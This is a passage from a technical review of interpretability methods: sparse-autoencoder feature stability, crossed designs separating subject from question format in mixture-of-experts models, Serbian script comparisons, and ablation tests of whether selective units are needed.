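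Brain imaging offers a precedent for finding a category that nobody had listed. Researchers had identified parts of the human visual system that respond selectively to faces, places, bodies and words, mostly by choosing a category and testing for it. In 2022, Khosla and colleagues instead broke down brain responses to thousands of photographs into a small number of components, without using category labels. They recovered components for all four known categories and an unexpected one for food, which colour, shape and texture could not explain. The researchers still had to name the components, and they could not have found the one for food if none of the photographs had shown food.

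### How learned features depend on the autoencoder

The categories a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on choices, including the number of features, the training text and even the random numbers used to start training. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of these random numbers alone. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on the same activations from GPT-2, in the same order. A feature counted as reappearing in another run if its cosine similarity to some feature in that run was at least 0.7.

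About 52 per cent of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs. About 10 per cent were unstable and reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The unstable features were active less often, and removing them damaged the rebuilt activations less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. They also tended to represent the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable features.

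Individual unstable features seldom reappeared from run to run, but as a group they covered a similar set of directions, called a subspace. Two autoencoders can divide the same subspace into different features, just as two maps of the same field can have different grid lines. Gerasimov and colleagues showed that this can happen using artificial data in which 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and another 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders almost always recovered the 80, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

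In GPT-2, the unstable features occupy a subspace with an effective size of about 60 per cent of the available dimensions. Two random subspaces of that size would already overlap considerably. The main directions found in one run closely fitted the unstable features of other runs, which suggests more overlap than chance would produce, but a comparison with random subspaces would make the case stronger.

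The share of unstable features also depends on the autoencoder's design and training. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the number of features active for each token from 32 to 80, the unstable share rose from 5 to 12 per cent. An older design had less than 1 per cent unstable features but rebuilt the activations less accurately. Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but it then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

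Gerasimov and colleagues also review evidence on the other choices. Leask and colleagues (2025) found that features change with the size of the dictionary, so a larger autoencoder does not simply add new features to those of a smaller one. Cho and colleagues (2025) reported that features became more consistent between runs when the training text came from the language model itself instead of an outside collection.

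Checking whether features reappear can reveal a problem that description scores don't detect. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but many features still got high scores for their automatic descriptions.

RouterInterp's descriptions worked about equally well with different autoencoders. On gpt-oss-20b, they scored 0.495 with an autoencoder that allowed 64 active features per token and 0.492 with one that allowed 128. Lasy and colleagues do not report how the number of clusters per expert varies between autoencoders. The features that best predict routing may be mostly stable, since unstable features tend to have small effects. But routing often depends on the exact token, and unstable features often respond to fragments of words, so some of the features that predict routing may be unstable.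 Repeating the count with several newly trained autoencoders would show how much the averages of 10.8 and 11.3 clusters per expert depend on the particular autoencoders used.

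## Separating subject from question format, and meaning from script

Taking categories from the model does not help separate two properties of the text that always occur together. Suppose all the medical text in a probe dataset consists of exam questions, and all the mathematical text consists of conversations. A neuron that activates more strongly on the medical text may be responding to medicine or to exam questions, and relabelling the same text cannot show which.

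A crossed design avoids this problem by including every combination of the two properties, so that the analyst can change one while holding the other fixed. Here are the average activations of three invented neurons:

| Neuron responds to | Medical exam questions | Medical conversations | Maths exam questions | Maths conversations | Subject effect | Format effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
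| Medicine | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Exam questions | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Medical exam questions only | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The subject effect is the difference between medicine and mathematics, averaged over the two formats. The format effect is the difference between exam questions and conversations, averaged over the two subjects. The interaction is how much the subject difference changes from one format to the other. An analyst with only medical exam questions and mathematics conversations would see values of 10 and 0, respectively, for all three neurons, and would probably call them all medical.

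Some category sets already suit this design. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts web pages separately by topic and by format, with 24 categories of each, which gives 576 combinations. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) crosses the language of a question with the culture it concerns. For example, it compares the neurons that respond when the same question about American preschools is asked in English and in Chinese.

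### Subject and format in six mixture-of-experts models

Zhou and colleagues used a partly crossed design on OLMoE, GLM-4.7-Flash and four Qwen models. They collected chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese text both as multiple-choice questions and as what they call generation, which included conversations, worked solutions and web text. They collected computer code only as generation. Each of the nine groups contained 128 documents, half for selecting neurons and half for checking the selection.

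They scored the importance of neuron $i$ for a group of texts by

$$I_i = \lVert w_i \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \big(g(t)\,a_i(t)\big)^2}.$$

Here $a_i(t)$ is the neuron's activation on token $t$, $g(t)$ is the routing weight of its expert, and $w_i$ is the vector the neuron writes out. Because the contributions are squared, a contribution of 10 on a single token counts as much as a contribution of 1 on each of 100 tokens.

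For each group and layer, they kept the top 6.25 per cent of neurons across all experts. Two random sets of this size would share 6.25 per cent of their members. Sets from the two halves of the same group shared 58 to 74 per cent, depending on the model, and sets from different groups shared 15 to 24 per cent.

These "different" groups include four pairs that share a subject or language but differ in format. The next table separates them. Its values are averages over the six models and four selection rates, from 1 to 12.5 per cent. Chinese text counts as a subject in the table.

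| Texts compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same subject, same format, new documents | 61% (generation), 67% (multiple choice) |
| Same subject, different format | 35% |
| Different subject, same format | 15% (generation), 21% (multiple choice) |
| Different subject, different format | 13% |
| Random sets | 6% |

The 13 per cent figure follows from the published averages. Of the 36 pairs of groups, 16 share a format, four share a subject, and the other 16 differ in both.

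If a study used only one format per subject, say medical exam questions and worked solutions in mathematics, the overlap would be about 13 per cent between subjects and more than 60 per cent within each. The analyst would attribute the whole gap of about 51 percentage points to subject. This would overstate the effect of subject only slightly, because changing the subject within one format lowers the overlap by 46 points.

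Calling the selected neurons "medical neurons" would be a mistake, because the selection also depends on question format. On average, a set chosen from multiple-choice questions shares 67 per cent of its members with a set chosen from new multiple-choice questions on the same subject, but only 35 per cent with a set chosen from questions on that subject in the other format. Nearly half of the overlap disappears when the format changes. An engineer who used these neurons to monitor medical conversations would be relying on many that matter mainly for exams.

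Different subjects also overlap more when they are all posed as multiple-choice questions (21 per cent) than as generation tasks (15 per cent). The "standing committee" study compared its exam subjects using only multiple-choice questions, which may have raised its overlaps too.

However, this experiment changed the source of the questions along with their format. The medical conversations and the medical exam questions come from different collections, and the multiple-choice mathematics group includes science questions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their groups combine several conditions. The 35 per cent figure therefore probably understates the overlap for identical content in two formats. An analyst could test this by asking the same exam questions with and without their answer options.

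The figures for new documents have the opposite problem, because both halves of a group come from the same collections. Neurons that respond to one collection's style will therefore appear in both halves. Choosing neurons using one collection of medical questions and checking them on another would show how much of the 67 per cent depends on style.

### Two null comparisons for neurons inside experts

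The overlap within a group could also arise because the router sends the group's tokens to the same few experts. In the Qwen3 model, the top tenth of experts held 67 per cent of a group's selected neurons on average. Two sets of neurons drawn mostly from the same experts will overlap even if the neurons are chosen at random within those experts.

Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated the overlap to expect from the number of neurons that each expert contributes. If expert $e$ has $N$ neurons and contributes $c_e$ of them to one set and $c'_e$ to the other, random selection within experts gives an expected overlap of

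$$O_{\text{count}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_e \frac{c_e\,c'_e}{N},$$

where $k$ is the size of each set. An OLMoE layer has 64 experts with 1,024 neurons each, so a set contains 4,096 neurons. If both sets drew 64 neurons from every expert, the expected overlap would be 6.25 per cent. If both drew 512 neurons from the same eight experts, it would be 50 per cent.

In Qwen3, this calculation gave an expected overlap of 38 per cent, but the actual overlap was 66 per cent. In Qwen1.5, the figures were 18 and 58 per cent. The actual overlap was higher than expected in every layer and for every group in all six models. So two samples of similar text share experts, and they also tend to make the same neurons important within those experts.

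This comparison doesn't rule out neurons that are important for every kind of text, which would appear in both halves of the medical group without having anything to do with medicine. To address this, Zhou and colleagues calculate how much the groups would overlap if each expert's neurons kept the same order of importance whatever the text. If an expert then contributed 100 neurons to the medical set and 60 to the mathematics set, all 60 would be in both sets. Adding up the smaller count for every expert gives an overlap between groups of 29 to 49 per cent, depending on the model. The actual overlap is much lower, at 15 to 24 per cent, so different groups must rely on different neurons within the same experts.

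The other null comparison, the enrichment test, checks whether an expert holds more than its share of a group's neurons. It uses only exclusive neurons, those selected for exactly one of the nine groups. Enrichment is the group's share of the expert's exclusive neurons divided by the group's share of all exclusive neurons in the layer.

Suppose medical questions account for 100 of a layer's 1,000 exclusive neurons. Two experts each have 20 of these medical neurons, so a count would not distinguish them. The first has 50 exclusive neurons in total, which gives it an enrichment of 4 (40 per cent divided by 10). The second has an enrichment of only 1 (10 per cent divided by 10) because it has more exclusive neurons overall, 200 in total.

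On average, 13 to 23 per cent of experts were enriched for a given group, and these experts held 66 to 83 per cent of the group's exclusive neurons. The test for enrichment treats neurons as independent draws, but an expert's neurons share its routing weights. They therefore tend to become important for a group together, which makes the test find enrichment too easily. Agreement with routing on new documents is better evidence. In five of the models, the enriched experts received at least 13 percentage points more of their own group's tokens than of other groups' tokens. In Qwen1.5, the difference was only 4 points.

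Even so, these experts can look mixed. In Qwen3, the experts enriched for a group received 40 per cent of that group's routing assignments and an average of 14 per cent of the other groups'. If all nine groups supplied equal numbers of tokens, only 26 per cent of the tokens reaching these experts would come from the group they are enriched for, which is still more than twice the base rate of 11 per cent. Someone reading a sample of those tokens would reasonably conclude that the experts had no single subject, although different neurons inside them matter for different groups.

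The link between enrichment and routing partly reflects how the score is calculated, because a neuron accumulates importance with every token its expert receives. Across experts, the correlation between enrichment for a group and a routing preference for it was 0.37 to 0.67. When Zhou and colleagues adjusted each neuron's score for the number of tokens its expert had processed, the correlation fell to between 0.16 and 0.38, so a fairly weak association remained.

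The enrichment results also depend on the choice of nine categories. The test keeps only neurons exclusive to one group, so it discards any neuron that matters for medicine in both question formats, even though these are the best candidates for medical neurons. In five of the six models, the two medical groups had the largest overlap of any pair, at 41 to 52 per cent, so the test discards many such neurons. Merging the two formats into one medical category before looking for exclusive neurons would give a better test of specialization by subject.

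Zhou and colleagues also tested whether subject preferences are really preferences for certain words by repeating the comparison with only the tokens that occurred in both halves of all nine groups. The overlap between groups rose, from 24 to 48 per cent in OLMoE, so differences in vocabulary explain part of the original result. But the gap between same-group and different-group overlap kept 74 to 91 per cent of its size, which shows that the same token makes different neurons important in different texts.

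Only six to 11 distinct tokens met this condition, depending on the model. They had to occur in Chinese text and computer code as well as English, so most were probably punctuation marks, digits or spacing. The result may not hold for words such as "court". Format still varied between some groups, and a full stop after an answer option may play a different role from one at the end of a sentence. Testing whether the models depend on these neurons would require ablation.

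### One language in two scripts

Researchers can hold meaning roughly constant across languages by translating the same text. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) used translated passages to compare how four models route English and 12 other languages. In three of the models, routing generally differed from English most in the first and last layers and least in the middle. The fourth, OLMoE, showed this pattern only for a few languages that it handles fairly well. The researchers could not match texts in this way when they compared mathematics and medicine, because nobody can turn a medical question into a mathematics question with the same content.

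Translation changes the words and often the script. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports similar routing for languages that belong to the same family or have similar writing systems. One of its examples is Russian and Ukrainian, which share both, so either family or script could explain their similar routing.

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) separated language from script by converting text into the Latin alphabet. They looked for neurons and sparse-autoencoder features that were active mainly for one language. The units they found for Hindi in its usual script were almost entirely different from those for Hindi in Latin letters. Across languages that do not normally use the Latin alphabet, the overlap between the two sets of units was typically below 0.3. If each language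 had been tested only in its usual script, many of these units would have looked like language detectors, even though they depend heavily on the script.

Converting the text may have changed more than the script, because some languages seldom appear in Latin letters in models' training data. Serbian avoids much of this problem. *A Survey of Resources and Methods for Natural Language Processing of Serbian* (Marovac, Avdić and Milošević, 2023) describes it as the only European language that formally has two alphabets, Cyrillic and Latin, and whose speakers use both. A simple program can convert one into the other without losing anything.

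*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts. Each appeared in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin, with a reworded version and an unrelated sentence for comparison. The main model was Gemma-3-27B. For each sentence, Karne recorded which sparse-autoencoder features were active at the last token, then compared these sets of features by Jaccard similarity.

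| What changes | Sentences compared | Jaccard similarity | Approximate share of features in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 | 84% |
| Wording | English and reworded English | 0.63 | 77% |
| Language | Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | 0.50 | 67% |
| Script, wording and language | English and reworded Russian | 0.39 | 56% |
| Everything, including meaning | English and unrelated Russian | 0.13 | 23% |

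The last column converts each similarity $J$ into $2J/(1+J)$, the share of one sentence's features that the other also has, assuming sets of equal size. Two sentences share more than half of their features when they differ in script, wording and language, compared with less than a quarter when they also differ in meaning. This is strong evidence that many of the features depend on what a sentence means.

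Some of the high similarity between the two Serbian scripts could come from features that respond to Serbian in general, whatever the sentence means. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026), an earlier study of five Gemma models using 30 groups of sentences, reports a similarity of 0.58 for the same Serbian sentence in two scripts and 0.28 for unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts. The language alone therefore cannot account for the overlap.

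Karne's result seems to contradict that of Verma and colleagues because the two studies counted different units. Verma and colleagues selected units that distinguish between languages, and those units depended on script. Karne counted every active feature, including the many that do not distinguish between languages. Most of a sentence's features can therefore stay the same across scripts even if nearly all the language-specific ones change.

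The exact similarities depend on the model and the autoencoder. After a change of script, similarity averaged 0.48 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.73 in Gemma. After rewording, it stayed between 0.4 and 0.6 across Llama's layers. Karne reports that a change of script still had the smallest effect, but because these figures are so close, the evidence that script matters less than wording is much less secure for Llama.

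### Labels that miss the same meaning in Serbian

A feature labelled "diseases" should respond to a sentence about diseases in any language the model understands. Karne tested such labels on features that were active for both the original English sentence and the reworded Russian one. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. A language model had written each label after reading the examples that most activated the feature. Another model then removed labels that described spelling, script or language rather than content.

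A miss occurs when one of these features is inactive for another version of the same sentence. The table gives the miss rates in the four layers for which Neuronpedia had labels:

| Layer | Reworded English | Original Russian | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic divided by Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
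| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

In layer 53, the features were inactive for an average of 30.1 per cent of sentences with the right meaning in the two Serbian versions, about four times the rate for reworded English. One feature, labelled "Olympic athletes", was active for a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Still, the features were active for about 70 per cent of the Serbian sentences with the right meaning, compared with roughly 4 per cent of unrelated ones, so they do respond to content in Serbian, but less reliably than in English.

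The fourfold difference is probably too high because of how Karne selected the features. Suppose one feature detects diseases in English and Russian, and another detects them in English and Serbian. The selection keeps the first and discards the second, so Serbian is bound to look worse. Karne acknowledges this and treats the differences between languages as upper limits. Selecting features through English and Serbian, then testing them on Russian, would show how much of the gap comes from the selection.

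The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is fairer because neither version was used to choose the features. The ratio of 1.35 in layer 53 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.23 to 1.48, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Layer 16 showed no clear difference.

Reading only the last token is a more serious limitation. Most of the sentences probably end with a full stop, so the test records what the model has carried forward to that point. A feature could respond to the Cyrillic word for "diseases" in the middle of a sentence but be inactive at the full stop, and the test would count this as a miss. The label might then be correct in Serbian, even though the feature's response ends sooner than in English.

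Karne chose the last token because the alternatives did not separate related sentences cleanly from unrelated ones. Taking each feature's highest activation anywhere in the sentence gave similarities close to 1, and averaging over tokens gave results that varied erratically between layers. Bandarkar and colleagues, who studied routing, did average over the whole passage, because routing varies so much between tokens. For the label test, an analyst could instead check whether each feature is active at the word that expresses its concept, in all four versions.

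Some of the misses are also weak evidence about translation. Karne inspected 60 of the Serbian misses and judged that 92 per cent of the labels at least partly described their features' strongest examples. But the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58 per cent of the missed sentences. For instance, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active for the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiations with prisoners. The label was already too narrow in English, much like the labels that fit only a BERT neuron's top ten sentences. Similar errors may affect the English miss rate, which this check did not cover.

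Removing the filter for content labels left the ratios between the two scripts almost unchanged. Karne takes this as a sign that the result is robust. It also suggests that the experiment measures how reliably features respond across languages, regardless of their labels. Either way, an auditor can't tell from the label "diseases" that the feature works less well in Serbian.

Smaller models had larger gaps between languages. In the last layer tested in Gemma-3-1B, features missed 54 per cent of the Serbian sentences and 6 per cent of the reworded English ones. In Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 33 and 10 per cent.

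Karne suggests that features are less reliable for kinds of text that were rare in training. Serbian makes up less than 0.3 per cent of web pages in a large public crawl, and by one estimate about 30 per cent of Serbian text online is in Cyrillic. The higher miss rate for Serbian Cyrillic could come from its rarity rather than from the script itself. The lower miss rate for Russian, which also uses Cyrillic, fits this explanation, although it may be lower partly because Russian text was used to select the features. Researchers could separate the two causes by training small models on Serbian text, varying the share of each script while keeping the sentences the same.

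## Whether units that prefer a category are needed for it

A unit can respond strongly to a category even if the network would handle that category just as well without the unit. Similarly, a network can encode the tense of a verb and never use it. A unit that responds strongly to a category can also be necessary for everything the network does. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to switch the unit off, or turn it up, and measure what changes.

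### The double dissociation

Measuring the damage to one category is not enough. Suppose a model answers questions about law and biology, and removing each of four invented units lowers its scores as follows:

| Unit removed | Drop in law (points) | Drop in biology (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 25 |
| C | 40 | 38 |
| D | 20 | 8 |

Removing unit C lowers the law score more than removing any other unit does, but the model needs C for both subjects. Removing unit D lowers the law score more than the biology score, which may be because D specializes in law or because the law questions are easier to disrupt. If removing a random unit also lowers the scores by 18 points in law and 7 in biology, D is no more specialized in law than a random unit.

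A claim of specialization needs a double dissociation, in which removing A harms law more than biology and removing B harms biology more than law. Fragile law questions cannot explain both results, because removing B would then also harm law more than biology.

Real tasks differ in how easily removing neurons disrupts them. Zhou and colleagues found that the important neurons inside experts vary with subject and question format. They also removed a random quarter of the expert neurons from each of their six models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, scores on two programming tests fell from 87 and 88 per cent to below 1 per cent. On two Chinese exams, the model scored only about nine points lower than a version that had lost the same number of its least important neurons. If someone had labelled the random neurons "programming neurons", these results would have seemed to confirm the label.

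Some studies require part of the pattern when they select units. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) keeps an attention head only if removing it harms the target task more than it harms three matched control tasks. This rule excludes units like C, but it excludes units like D only if the control tasks are as easily disrupted as the target task.

### Class selectivity and damage in image classifiers

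An influential early test, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), found almost no link between a unit's selectivity and its importance. The researchers scored each unit's selectivity for the class that activated it most on average, using the measure that Gale and colleagues call CCMAS. They then set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's error on test images rose.

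In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. That negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Highly selective units in an ImageNet classifier also mattered no more than others. Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, which can also be high for units that carry information about several classes. They cautioned that they had tested selectivity only for whole classes, not for simpler features.

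Their measure of damage combines all the classes, which can hide the damage that losing a specialized unit should cause. If a network has 1,000 equally common classes and a unit matters to only one of them, removing it can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues therefore measured the damage to each class separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They removed a unit that responds to beds from a version of AlexNet that recognizes 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Those two classes account for about half of the overall loss, since their combined loss of 38 points, averaged over 365 classes, is about 0.1 points.

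Across the network's units, higher selectivity went with less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to the worst-affected class. The two studies are therefore compatible. They reached opposite conclusions about whether selective units matter because only one sorted the outcomes by class.

Measuring only the worst-affected of 365 classes somewhat exaggerates the damage from removing a unit. Each class had 200 test images. If removing a unit turned an average of about ten right answers per class wrong and about ten wrong answers right, all by chance, accuracy on the worst-affected class would still drop by about 7 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points, and chance may have contributed to the smaller of these drops. Chance cannot explain the 50-point drop on waterfalls after a waterfall unit was removed.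 The correlation also does not show whether the worst-affected class is the one the unit prefers, although the two matched well in the published examples.

Another study used different input categories, the orientations of lines. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Ukita (2018) found that removing units selective for orientation harmed accuracy more than removing less selective ones. The networks differed as well as the categories, but a unit that contributes little when judged by one set of categories could easily be important when judged by another.

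Ablation also cannot show whether a network had to develop selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos penalized class selectivity during training. The networks performed about as well without selectivity, and sometimes better. A trained network may depend on its bed unit even though it could have learned to recognize bedrooms another way.

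### Ski resorts, trees and doors

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier by how much removing each one hurt performance on the training images. They made a separate ranking for each kind of scene, then removed the top units together and tested the network on new images. For ski resorts, the four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

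| Units removed | Ski resort against all other scenes (chance is 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The results were similar for the other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced its accuracy to 53.0 per cent on average, close to chance.

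This comes close to a double dissociation, because each scene had its own set of 20 units and removing them did little harm to the average scene. But a small average drop can include large drops for similar scenes. An average drop of 0.7 points across 365 scenes adds up to about 255 points, and ski resorts can account for at most 100 of them. Other scenes must have lost at least 155 points in total, and these may well have been snowy or mountainous scenes.

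The researchers chose these units by how much damage removing them caused, and looked at the labels afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that important units often have sensible labels, but not that a unit labeled "snow" is usually important. They also found that units important to many kinds of scene matched object concepts better than units important to only one. An analyst who sorted the damage by scene would call a snow detector a generalist, but one who sorted it by object might call it a specialist.

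Researchers chose units by label in a network that generates pictures of churches, removing the 20 whose activity best overlapped with trees. The area of trees in 10,000 generated pictures fell by 53.3 per cent. The buildings stayed the same, and the network filled in walls and windows that the trees had hidden. This is good evidence that the units help to draw trees in particular, although almost half of the tree area remained without them.

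They also activated 20 door units, which added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky. The matching removal test would have switched off the door units and checked that the doors disappeared while the trees remained.

### Domain experts and driver experts

In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked separately for experts that a domain uses heavily and experts that affect the output. They studied Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE on three "domains": emotions in television dialogue, the MMLU exam and school mathematics problems.

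They identify domain experts with the score

$$S_i(D) = (1 - H_i(D))\,A_i(D),$$

where $A_i(D)$ is how often expert $i$ is active on domain $D$. The term $H_i(D)$ is the average of $-p\log p$, where $p$ is the weight that the router gives the expert. It is meant to measure the router's uncertainty, but with natural logarithms $-p\log p$ never exceeds 0.37. The factor $1 - H_i(D)$ therefore stays between 0.63 and 1, and the score mostly reflects how often the expert is active. An expert that is always active in all three domains would score highly in each.

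The paper is also inconsistent about what the score means. By its definition, high scores are a sign of specialization, but when discussing the results, it interprets unusually low scores as a sign of specialization too.

Driver experts are those with a large effect on the model's output. To find them, the researchers changed an expert's routing score by 1 and measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after the change.

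They say that the two groups may share experts, but do not report how many. Their lists of typical tokens suggest some overlap, since "sum" and "average" appear for both groups in mathematics. To test the groups, they multiplied the experts' routing scores by a factor such as 1.2 or 0.8. The table gives the average change in accuracy across the three models, in percentage points:

| Change | Mathematics | MMLU | Emotions |
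|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts raised | +1.5 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| Driver experts raised | +1.5 | +0.6 | +4.0 |
| Domain experts lowered | −2.0 | −1.2 | −6.7 |
| Driver experts lowered | −6.6 | −0.8 | −9.6 |

The gains average 1.5 points for domain experts and 2.0 for driver experts across the three domains. The paper's summary gives 2.08 and 3.00 per cent.

In mathematics, raising either group gave scores identical to four decimal places in all three models. Lowering one group gave clearly different scores from lowering the other, which suggests that the groups contain different experts, so the identical scores may be an error in the table.

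Lowering the driver experts did more harm in two of the three domains, which is unsurprising because the researchers had selected them for their effect on the output. A claim about domains also needs a run with randomly chosen experts and a test of one domain's experts on another, such as the mathematics experts on emotions. The results include neither, so the experts may be equally important in every domain.

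### Raising the weight of one expert

The strongest claim that single experts serve a subject also lacks these comparisons. When Do and colleagues tripled the routing weight of the top-ranked mathematics expert in each of their ten models, scores improved by 3 to 45 per cent. They tested the models on a tenth of the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects, so a tenth of one subject is a small sample, and a gain of 3 per cent could come from a few questions. The largest gains are too big for that, but they could have other causes. The paper reports no run that strengthened a random expert, or an equally active expert that ranked low. It also does not test the mathematics expert on other subjects, since its "non-target" results come from other, mostly harder, benchmarks in the same subjects.

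A general improvement would weaken the claim, and the results for one model suggest there was one. In further tests, Do and colleagues strengthened a small group of experts for each subject, which raised the chemistry score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 50.2 to 79.2 per cent. RICE, a rival method that strengthens experts associated with reasoning, raised it to 78.0 per cent. A gain of 28 points without any chemistry experts suggests that the unmodified model was failing for some general reason, such as getting lost in long calculations. In the other three models, RICE helped little or lowered scores, and the subject experts did better on average, so a general fault is unlikely to explain every gain.

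The paper also varied the settings for biology in the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which scored 76.4 per cent unmodified. Strengthening the top 20 experts fivefold raised the score to 78.7, while strengthening only the top five or ten lowered it to about 73. Reducing the weights of the same 20 experts to a tenth gave 77.0, slightly above the unmodified score. If these experts were necessary for biology, the score should have fallen.

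With 717 biology questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so neither 77.0 nor 78.7 is clearly different from 76.4. The paper's main results also use 78.7, the highest score among the settings it tried on those questions.

### Sentences written to trigger an expert

Herbst and colleagues ran a test with sentences written from an expert's label. Each sentence had a trigger word, at which the expert should be active, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In a sentence about addressing the elephant in the room, the trigger was the "the" before "room" and the target was "room".

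The test used new sentences based on the label, so it can reveal labels that are too broad, which a list of top examples cannot. The labelled expert was usually among the top eight contributors, but OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts for each token, so this mainly shows that the router chose that expert. The router chooses an average expert for one token in eight, so the labels do predict routing.

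The control sentences, which were written for other experts, are weaker evidence than they seem. The router did not send them to the tested expert in 80 per cent of cases, so it did send them there in 20 per cent. An average OLMoE expert receives only 12.5 per cent of tokens, which means the tested experts received the control sentences slightly more often than expected by chance.

Herbst and colleagues call the results causal, although they did not remove any experts.

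### Removing the neurons that matter most to a subject

Zhou and colleagues did remove units. For each of their nine groups of text, they switched off the 10 per cent of expert neurons with the highest importance scores and tested the model on tasks from the same subject or language. These are some of the results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with the random-removal scores worked out from two of the paper's tables:

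| Test | Original | Random 10% removed | Neurons from generation texts removed | Neurons from multiple-choice texts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 98.2% | 93.3% | 0% | no such set |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 97.1% | 96.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 65.4% | 60.2% | 52.8% | 52.2% |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 84.4% | 82.8% | 76.8% | 37.4% |

Across all six models, removing the selected neurons did more damage than removing random ones in 94 of 96 comparisons. The importance scores therefore identify neurons that performance on these tasks depends on. Both exceptions were medical scores in Qwen1.5, which rose from 14.6 per cent to 35.4 and 46.4. The original model had answered "maybe" to 472 of 500 questions, and the damaged versions mostly switched to "yes" or "no". Always answering "yes" would have scored 55.2 per cent, so the higher scores do not mean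 that the model's medical knowledge improved.

Zhou and colleagues do not report how removing the mathematics neurons affected medicine or programming. Nine sets of neurons and nine tests give 81 pairings for each model, and the paper covers only the 16 in which the set matches the test. Removing random neurons is a weak substitute for the missing pairings, because the selected neurons contribute more to the model's activity, and removing any set of highly active neurons might stop the model from writing coherent solutions.

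Removing a selected set does not always have such drastic effects. Without the neurons selected using Chinese generation texts, Qwen3.5 still scored 76.8 per cent on Chinese exams. But the random removals suggest that exams with four options per question may be much harder to disrupt than programming tests. Running the other 65 pairings would show whether the damage is specific to a subject.

### When other parts compensate

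Removing a necessary unit should harm a model's performance, but a model may also use a unit that it can do without. Suppose two units each carry the information that a model needs for legal questions. Removing either one has no effect because the other is enough, but removing both lowers the model's score by 30 points. An analyst who tested units one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

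*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that, in a network with specially designed units, switching off a unit that distinguished grammatical words from content words had a negligible effect on the model's predictions. Many units shared the direction that represented this distinction, and removing that whole direction did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size.

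Single units are sometimes enough to separate two tasks. Saha and colleagues also studied a type of recurrent network in which 74 per cent of the neurons were specialized for one of the two tasks, and ablating neurons produced a clear double dissociation, with an index of 0.59. In the type whose tasks relied on groups of directions, the index reached only 0.08, even when they searched for the best way to divide the neurons between the tasks.

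A network can also compensate for a removed part during a single run. Hu and colleagues note in their comparison of interpretability with neuroscience that later parts of a language model can partly repair the effect of removing an attention head, and that the amount of repair varies with the input. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router can replace a removed expert with the expert it ranked next.

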